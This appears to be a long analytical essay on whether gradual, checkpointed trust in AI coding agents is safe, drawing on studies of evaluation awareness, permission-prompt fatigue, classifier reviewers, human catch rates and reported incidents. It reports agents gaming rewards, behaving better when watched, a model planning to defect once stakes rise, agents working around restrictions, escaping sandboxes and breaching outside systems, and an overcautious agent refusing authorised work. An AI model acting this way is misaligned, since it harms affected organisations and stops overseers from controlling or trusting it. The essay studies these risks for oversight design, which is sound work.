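*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) traces the origin of the remarks. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during a period of training meant only to improve its abilities. Nobody had trained it on such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, since in one test the model reasoned about oversight more and more often while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

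The study uses "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's own scenario. This fits the ticket company's concern better than evaluation awareness does, because its agent may know the work is real and still expect an engineer to read the changed lines. In one example, the instructions told the model not to use code for its calculations. It considered whether anyone could find out if it did, concluded that the code would be visible, and decided to obey. A reviewer would have recorded a clean run, but that run would have been poor evidence of what the model does when it thinks nobody can see.

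But awareness of oversight did not reliably make the model behave well. In several of the tests it reasoned at length about hidden checks and still misbehaved about as often as before.

It can be hard to tell whether a clean record reflects a real improvement. In a test where the model could falsify a log, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% late in that training to 0.7% in the released version, and the rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or not to write down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI says it is still working on ways to distinguish the two.

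Written metagaming seems to be rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled recent conversations between its staff and Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT answers. The model did not show awareness of where it had been deployed in any of the confirmed cases.

According to the trade news site Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The AI news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned it much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may be aware of being tested more often than it mentions. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" either way about the model's alignment, because Astra was so often aware of being tested.

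OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now includes a similar warning, added on 9 September, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This makes the 0% in OpenAI's test of authorised targets harder to interpret, though it may well reflect a real improvement.

### An agent that waits

An agent might also behave well now because good behaviour will bring it more freedom later. Economists have studied the same problem among people. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) models two partners who decide together how much is at stake in their relationship. Each can cooperate or betray the other, and neither knows whether the other is trustworthy.

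*Starting Small and Commitment* has encouraging results for gradual trust. In its best equilibria, partners generally start with low stakes and raise them over time, and trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly. Trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first. The intuition, according to a grant summary on Grantome, is that someone who wouldn't benefit from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while little is at stake.

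Whether an agent waits to defect depends on how fast the stakes grow. Suppose there are three stages, with stakes of 1, 10 and 100. The agent can defect once, which gains it whatever is at stake at that stage and ends its deployment. It discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per stage, so a gain of 100 at the next stage is worth 90 to it now.

At the first stage, defecting gains 1, while waiting for the third stage is worth 0.9² × 100 = 81. At the second, defecting gains 10 and waiting is worth 90. The agent therefore waits at both stages, then defects at the third and takes the 100, because no stage follows. Its record at the first two stages is perfect, as a trustworthy agent's would be, so if the manager thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance she had an agent like this, she should still think so when she opens the third stage.

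Such an agent waits whenever the discounted later stake is larger than the present one. To make it defect at the start, the company would have to raise the stakes by less than 11% at a time, and raising them from 1 to 100 would then take at least 44 steps. Few companies would go that slowly, and a faster increase gives the agent a reason to wait, even though the stages look cautious.

Unlike in Watson's model, only the ticket company is unsure whom it is dealing with. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* analyses a three-period game with the same one-sided uncertainty, in which an employer hires an agent who may be good or bad. The employer still does best by starting small and raising the stakes gradually. If the stakes start high, a bad agent has no reason to build a reputation and takes what it can. Low early stakes can therefore be useful because they encourage good behaviour,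 even when that behaviour reveals little about the agent.

### Agents that give themselves away

Most untrustworthy agents may not be this patient. An impatient agent takes the small gain at once. A careless agent makes mistakes whatever the stakes, and an inconsistent one may plan to wait but fail to. Early stages are very effective at exposing all three.

Suppose the manager initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is trustworthy, a 10% chance that it is careless and fails in 5% of runs, and a 10% chance that it is waiting. A careless agent has less than a 5% chance of completing sixty runs without a failure. After sixty clean runs, she should therefore put the chance that the agent is careless at about 0.5%. The chance that it is waiting rises slightly, to 11%, because carelessness has become much less likely.

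Most of the evidence on current models points to careless and inconsistent misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in nearly half of OpenAI's test cases, which would not help a model trying to earn trust. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved within a few weeks of internal release, while Anthropic was monitoring them. Hägele and colleagues found that failures become more incoherent in long runs, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many stages. And o3 often misbehaved even when it reasoned that there might be hidden checks.

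The LessWrong post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reaches a similar view about a model that reasons extensively about its rewards. According to the post, the model probably isn't coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it isn't capable enough at long tasks. But developers increasingly train models for long tasks, so this reassurance may not last.

The evidence is also biased, because agents that fail early end up in incident reports, while an agent waiting until a later stage to misbehave would look trustworthy. The many visible failures show that careless agents are common, but they are only weak evidence that no agents are waiting.

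A more likely problem in the near future is an agent that has no long-term plan but behaves better when it expects people to check its work. The company can test for this by reducing visible review before it gives the agent riskier work. For a month, it might let the agent send small login fixes to the shared code without waiting for approval, while the harness keeps full logs and engineers read them afterwards. If the agent behaves worse than it did under full review, the company finds out from a few bad login fixes rather than from failures in the payment system. The test would not catch an agent that behaves well only until it gets access to payments.

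## What human reviewers catch during a run

How much a clean record shows depends on how many failures the reviewers notice. After 250 clean runs, the upper bound on the serious failure rate is 1.2%, but it rises to about 3% if reviewers notice 39% of serious failures, and to nearly 9% if they notice 14%. Both detection rates come from 2026 experiments in which researchers planted faults in an agent's work and counted how many of the faults people caught. These experiments test the fourth premise directly, while agreement rates like those of the Utah doctors can't test it without an independent record of which decisions were wrong.

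### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of the prompts asking them to approve an action. By August 2026, when auto mode became the default, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

Anthropic sees this high approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. The rate alone can't establish that, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of them. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual actions, though plans may need changing more often. About half of active command-line users have also written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission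 prompts.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. If each job took forty actions, an engineer at the ticket company who approved every action would reach her fiftieth prompt during the second job of the day.

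The exact figures may not carry over to her. The testers had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and Anthropic was about to replace the prompts with its own product. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because people refused only 17% of dangerous commands while they were still fresh. Some presumably didn't read the prompts or didn't understand what the command would do. Showing people fewer prompts would help, but probably not enough.

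### An automatic reviewer

In auto mode, another language model acts as a classifier and makes most of these decisions. Actions that only read files skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. Every other action goes through a fast first pass that leans towards blocking. If the first pass would block the action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

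The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes tool results so that instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier.

In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff. If the ticket company's 2,400 actions a day were similar, it could expect about ten false alarms a day. The first pass alone would have produced about 200 a day. The second pass removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do more than its user wanted. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two passes together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both passes could plausibly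 be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

False alarms are less disruptive here than they would be with a human reviewer, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user.

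Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, many more than the testers did. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. If both had needed to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, so adding the testers would have raised auto mode's block rate by less than one percentage point.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer habits or different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is good advice if they review more carefully than the testers did.

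Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has also made automated review the default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that Cursor's classifier can open project files to check what a script does before the agent runs it. Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of conversations. Interruptions are therefore rare, but Cursor gives no miss rate, so these figures don't show how many dangerous actions get through.

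### Approving less and interrupting more

Users were moving away from approving each action well before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

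The longest turns also grew longer between late September 2025 and early January 2026. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat after mid-January. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it, along with better models.

The agent also stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. In 11%, it stopped to get approval before acting.

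Anthropic reads these figures as showing that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and intervening, though the figures could also mean that oversight is eroding, because people check fewer actions as the agent works for longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, gives some support to the first reading. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. An engineer may well use her attention better in deciding that a login fix must not touch the customer database than in approving forty commands. Less intervention can also accompany better work. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in late 2025 while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

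The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of watchfulness than it looks. Someone who is asked to approve each action can refuse at the prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. After she switches to automatic approval, she would interrupt more often even if she were no more watchful. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also doesn't help when a command finishes in a second.

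Complex work also seems to get less human involvement. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing only the output doesn't reliably catch their errors.

Users seem to be shifting from approving actions to watching the agent and intervening, and the approvals they are giving up probably caught little. It is unclear whether watching and intervening catches more, because Anthropic counted interruptions but did not measure how many harmful actions they prevented.

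### Faults in code that passes its checks

Many of an agent's mistakes are harder to see than a dangerous command in the prompt, because the work looks finished and passes the available tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studies how well people catch such mistakes.

Researchers gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a fault that the checks did not detect, such as a missed requirement. They told participants beforehand that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

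Reviewers found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Time spent on a task was a much better guide than confidence to whether participants had resolved the silent fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A manager would learn more about how carefully an engineer reviewed a fix from what she tested than from how sure she feels.

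A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%), so a larger study is needed to test this. If the effect is real, a reviewer's attention will be weakest after a run of good work, which is when a manager is most likely to give the agent more autonomy.

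This study used artificial tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight do the same. Professional engineers who know their own code may do better. But each participant had only one short function to check, while a real change can run to hundreds of lines.

### How far apart to put the checks

The catch rate matters a great deal to how much good a checkpoint does. A simple model of failure shows this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work stays the same however far it has got. If its half-life is h, it completes a task of length t with probability

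2^(−t/h).

An agent's half-life and a task's length are both measured by how long a person would need for the work. An agent with a half-life of 4 hours completes 50% of 4-hour tasks and 25% of 8-hour tasks.

Now suppose a reviewer checks the work every hour and has the agent redo any hour that she finds has failed. An hour of work succeeds with probability s = 2^(−1/4), or 84%. If she catches a share c of failures, the work she eventually accepts for that hour is good with probability

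s / [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)].

With c = 0.9, each hour is good about 98% of the time, and all eight hours are good 86% of the time. With c = 0.5, those figures fall to 91% and 49%.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, that each is visible by the next check and reversible, and that the reviewer never rejects good work. It also assumes that a failure she misses ruins the task. Under the same assumptions, other intervals give these results:

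| Time between checks | Success if reviewers catch 90% | Success if they catch 50% | Hours of agent work, with repeats, at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 87% | 49% | 8.6 |
| 1 hour | 86% | 49% | 9.3 |
| 2 hours | 85% | 47% | 10.9 |
| 4 hours | 83% | 44% | 14.5 |
| 8 hours (one check at the end) | 77% | 40% | 24.6 |

Checking more often saves the agent a lot of repeated work but raises the success rate surprisingly little. Even with continuous checking, success would reach only 87% if reviewers catch 90% of failures and 50% if they catch half, so raising it further requires reviewers to catch a larger share of failures.

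More frequent checks can lower the agent's success rate if they tire the reviewer. If going from hourly to half-hourly checks lowers her catch rate from 90% to 80%, the agent's success rate falls from 86% to 75%, slightly below the rate with a single check at the end by a fresh reviewer. With hourly checks and the 39% catch rate for silent faults, the agent would succeed 42% of the time. At the 13.6% catch rate for dangerous commands, it would succeed 30% of the time, hardly better than with no review. These experiments measured different kinds of fault, so the last two success rates are only illustrations.

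### Whether the half-life still holds

Ord based his half-life model on data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The model assumes a constant hazard, so the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent then, the 80% length was about a quarter of the 50% length (15 minutes against 59). METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% lengths are 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% lengths, so agents are less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts.

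Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted Gus Hamilton's conclusion that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton's reanalysis fitted a curve that lets the hazard change over time.

But such curves compare different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of its tasks and 1 hour on the rest. Across all tasks, it fails 27% of the time in the first hour. In the fifth hour, only about 7% of the remaining runs fail, because most of the hard tasks have failed by then. The hazard appears to fall steeply even though it is constant within every task.

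*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the two kinds of curve usually fitted to such data can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however good the data. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they show how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. Zhao uses repeated runs to reject a constant or falling hazard for five leading models in an earlier METR data release. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. The analysis also relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, so whether agents get more or less reliable during a task remains open.

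This uncertainty changes the spacing example only moderately. If the hazard falls as Hamilton's curves suggest (a shape parameter of 0.7, where 1 means constant) and the agent starts afresh after every check, it keeps returning to its least reliable period. Hourly checks that catch 90% of failures would then give 79% success instead of 86%. If the hazard rises by a similar amount (a shape of 1.3), the same checks would give 91%.

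The assumption that failures are independent is a bigger worry. Zhao notes that in METR's data, an agent's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if failures were independent. An agent that fails a segment once may therefore fail it again in the same way. Catching the failure is still useful, but the engineer may have to change the instructions or do that part herself, which takes far more of her time than asking for another attempt.

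### Who decides when the agent stops

Reviewers can use checkpoints at fixed times or steps to catch errors that both the agent and a classifier have missed, but they also spend attention on good work. Many organisations still keep the intervals short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

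Reviewing only some of the work saves time, but how much depends on the agent as well as the rule for choosing cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example from *READY or Not* in which two systems had almost the same accuracy without human review. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At sixty jobs a day, that is about 24 reviews versus 18.

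The agent can choose which cases a human reviews by asking when it is unsure, or software outside the agent can choose them by stopping it when an action looks risky. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compared these approaches with agents that managed simulated staff records and computer systems. In 120 scenarios the agent was supposed to stop, because it lacked a required detail, couldn't confirm the state of the system, or had no clear permission for a consequential step. In 24 others the user had supplied whatever was missing, and the agent was supposed to go ahead.

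Each agent first worked without any policy on stopping. It then received written instructions to pause when something was missing. In the third version, software checked each tool call before it ran, and a separate model judged whether the user had authorised the action. The software could block the call and name what was missing. The table gives the share of hazardous scenarios stopped, followed by the share of authorised work completed, for four of the seven models:

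| Model | No policy | Written instructions | Enforced checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

Written instructions made GPT-4o stop much more often when it should, but it completed only 1 of the 24 authorised tasks. At the ticket company, an agent like that would send the engineer so many needless questions that she would soon stop reading them. The enforced checks stopped the most hazardous actions for all seven models. They also let through more authorised work than the written instructions did, except with Llama 3.1 8B.

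The test favoured the enforced checks because the hazards were of the three kinds they were designed to find. The checks would miss an agent that publishes the wrong file with all the details filled in and the user's permission. The researchers also didn't measure how well people respond once the agent has stopped. In real use a person then has to answer, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were prompted to review.

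The ticket company could reasonably use all three kinds of checkpoint. Its agent can ask when a request is ambiguous, and the harness can stop the agent before it sends anything to the live servers. An engineer can review every finished login fix, starting with the requirements and testing each requirement instead of relying on the agent's own tests.

The manager should also measure what share of faults these reviews catch, since she can't infer it from her engineers' confidence. Over a month, she could plant twenty known faults among the fixes and keep them from reaching customers. If the engineers catch eight, their catch rate is 40%, which is closer to the table's 50% column than to its 90% column, and checking twice as often would not make up the difference.

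## Pausing, undoing and the point of no return

The argument's fifth premise is that people can still stop or undo what has gone wrong once they notice it. In July 2026, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of a case in which it was mostly able to do so.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old claim in geometry. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use of it internally.

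OpenAI's earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction. Its new model often kept trying, and sometimes got past it. The company's tests before deployment had not revealed this, which suggests that tests designed for shorter tasks can miss such behaviour.

In one incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. Each of its steps could look acceptable alone, but together they led towards an outcome that nobody would have approved. A control that judges one action at a time is badly suited to catching this, but someone reading the whole run could have seen the problem, because the model openly wrote that it was working around a safeguard.

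After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests because it wanted tests that resembled real runs in kind and length. The company says improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures. Its models had also been getting worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, so it trained the model further to remember them, which kept it aligned for longer.

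OpenAI also added an automated monitor that reviews the full sequence of the agent's actions so far for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

The monitor adds a human checkpoint during a run only when something looks wrong, which should tire people less than constant prompts do. But the user who decides probably wants the work finished, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

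OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the misses to be of low severity. The low severity was partly luck. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on a machine, but the command timed out.

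OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which doesn't give the number of replays or sessions, so outsiders can't put an upper bound on the failure rate. For example, 300 independent sessions without a serious failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of one in 100. The replays also covered failures that OpenAI already knew about, whereas it had paused the model because of failures its tests had missed. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer can stop an agent and repair known faults, but weaker evidence about how the safeguards will handle new ones.

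A much larger failure came to light elsewhere in the company. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published its account, it shut down a service used for training because agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. During cybersecurity evaluations that month, agents had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had focused on internal use and major training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

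### A result that OpenAI could not take back

The long-running model also caused an incident that pausing it could not fully undo. OpenAI had it compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The long-running model found a significantly better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each training step.

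OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, and published the method.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several participants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive world records cite it, and they lowered the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 set one of them while another company was evaluating it on the contest. Claude had found the submission, built on the method and credited OpenAI's model.

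The harm was probably small, and the other contestants gained a good idea. If the model had published customer records, OpenAI could have removed them just as quickly but would have had just as little control over the copies. The useful time to intervene was the hour before publication, when the model was repeatedly trying to get past a restriction.

### What people can undo

An action is reversible if people can restore things to how they were. It is compensable if they can't do that but can largely make up for the harm, and irreversible if they can do neither.

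| Kind of action | Example at the ticket company | What people can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a file that has a saved copy | Restore the file |
| Compensable | Cancelling a seat that another customer then buys | Give a refund or a better seat |
| Irreversible | Publishing customers' names and home addresses | Remove the page and limit further copying |

A single mistake can have both reversible and irreversible effects. If an agent publishes card numbers and addresses, banks can replace the cards, but nobody can make the addresses private again. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) similarly points out that restoring a project's files doesn't retract a message the agent has already sent.

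The company can also make more actions reversible. A backup lets an engineer undo a deletion, and a ten-minute delay on outgoing email leaves time to cancel a message. These measures support the fifth premise without requiring better predictions of the agent's behavior.

Shi and DiFranzo follow each consequential action from the permission that allowed it, through the record and the checkpoint, to recovery and any complaint by those affected. A failure at any step can make the other controls much less useful. For instance, if an agent has permission to cancel seats, a perfect log doesn't help the customer unless someone checks the cancellation in time or can provide another seat.

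Arithmetic shows why the timing of the checkpoint matters. Suppose a fraction p of actions are wrong, each wrong action does harm H, and a reviewer catches a share c of the mistakes. If she reviews actions beforehand, the expected harm per action is p·H·(1 − c). If she reviews them afterwards, and people can undo or make good a share r of the harm she finds, it is

p·H·(1 − c·r).

Suppose one action in 200 is wrong, each wrong action does £1,000 of harm, and a reviewer catches 80% of mistakes. Without review, the average harm is £5 per action. Review before the action cuts this to £1. Review afterwards also cuts it to £1 if the harm is fully reversible, but only to £3 if people can reverse half of it, and not at all if they can reverse none. Reviewing an irreversible action afterwards may still prevent the next mistake, but a checkpoint for that action has to come before it.

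It can be hard to tell which action is the point of no return. An engineer who reviews a fix before it enters the shared code is early enough if merging is the consequential step, but Shi and DiFranzo note that the review comes too late if a test has already called an outside service or a command has exposed a secret. They propose stopping the agent just before a change that is hard to reverse and showing the reviewer what will change, which records it affects and what remains uncertain.

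Shi and DiFranzo looked for these controls in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described the tools that let an agent act, but only 6 clearly described where checkpoints were placed, and only 2 clearly described how to recover from mistakes. Another 38 partially described recovery. One person classified most of the material, and developers may have controls they don't describe. The audit therefore can't establish how many agents lack a way to recover from mistakes, but it suggests outsiders can rarely check.

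### How quickly companies stopped their agents

Stopping an agent takes time even after a monitor detects a problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run, which should have had no access to the live internet, reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network controls. The monitor detected this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* (Mediafax, Romania). The run then continued for about two and a half hours. It had failed to stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether to stop it, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026).

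An agent that acts every ten seconds would take about 108 actions before the person started reviewing and another 900 before the run ended. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert unless they could show it was a false alarm. But its monitor gave some incidents of this kind a lower severity than expected, Mediafax reports. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, reviewers sometimes concluded that it had not reached the outside service, even though its requests had gone out.

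*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At the same pace, a model would take only three or four actions in that time. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something gives the order, and OpenAI has published no independent test results. In September, most of the delay came before anyone gave the order.

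People can also miss an incident for weeks. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health-services portal and opened some private files. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later and told the Australian government 30 days after that. The authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. Even a fast shutdown system would not have helped during those 54 days, because nobody knew about the incident.

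After the September incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It ended the pause after 11 days and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before resuming training. Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems but had not verified the company's fixes for them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

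The September pause was at least OpenAI's third of the year, counting the one for the long-running model. In August, the company reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. Norway's Teknisk Ukeblad reports in *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* that OpenAI expects to need more pauses.

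After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, halted riskier training (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). By the end of August it had resumed the outside evaluations and most of the training.

An earlier case at Anthropic was much easier to repair. In February, staff saw Claude Mythos Preview learning to game its rewards in training, for example by piling caveats onto its answers to look honest. They discarded three days of training and went back to a copy of the model saved before it had learned this. Developers can reverse a mistake in training if they notice it and have kept a saved copy, though they lose some time and computing. They can't restore outside organizations such as Hugging Face or the Australian government in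 this way.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the first stage of training its next model, although no incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Smaller research projects continue.

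These cases support the fifth premise for current agents, since both companies stopped their models, made changes and resumed within days or weeks. But most of the pauses came after an agent had done something it shouldn't have, often to somebody else's systems. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### The moon-rocket argument

Some critics think this kind of correction will stop working when it matters most. Rogero (2025), in *Labs lack the tools to course-correct*, compares AI development to launching a rocket at the Moon without knowing orbital mechanics. A rocket simply pointed at the Moon will almost certainly miss, and it won't carry enough fuel for small thrusters to correct so large an error. Test flights in the atmosphere don't teach the builders how to steer in space.

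Rogero uses "space" to mean the conditions in which an AI is clever enough that it could probably kill everyone. He thinks a likely point of no return is when AI systems do nearly all AI research themselves. After that, he expects earlier work to determine most of what happens, so people need to do most of the safety work beforehand.

The straight-line spacecraft gives this idea a precise form. A velocity error v on a trip of length T needs a correction of v·T/(T − t) at time t. If the craft has enough fuel to change its velocity by F, the last time at which a burn can remove the whole miss is

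T · (1 − v/F).

If a craft's velocity is off by 1 m/s on a three-day trip, fuel for a 3 m/s change allows a full correction until the end of day two. With fuel for only 0.9 m/s, the formula puts that deadline before launch, so the craft can never fully correct its course in flight. Rogero thinks AI companies are in that position. He writes that "the metaphorical equivalent of orbital mechanics has yet to be invented" and calls this his main crux.

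In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the time when an AI can't yet overpower people "Before" and the time when it can "After". They argue that people can safely test an AI only Before, but that its good behaviour has to continue After.

### The objection, premise by premise

The first premise is that reviewers can observe what matters. Rogero accepts that researchers can monitor AI systems but doubts that they understand the systems well enough to interpret what they see. Researchers can already interpret some of it. A reader of the long-running model's output could see that it was working around a safeguard, but nobody can calculate from such output what a model will do next month.

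The second premise requires people to limit what the agent can do until the next checkpoint. Rogero expects errors to compound as AI systems build their successors, so a small fault in one model may be impossible to repair a few models later. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's research environments also show how hard it is to contain a capable agent. But OpenAI had asked them to look for flaws and repaired the ones they found, so the test also shows that people can strengthen the limits.

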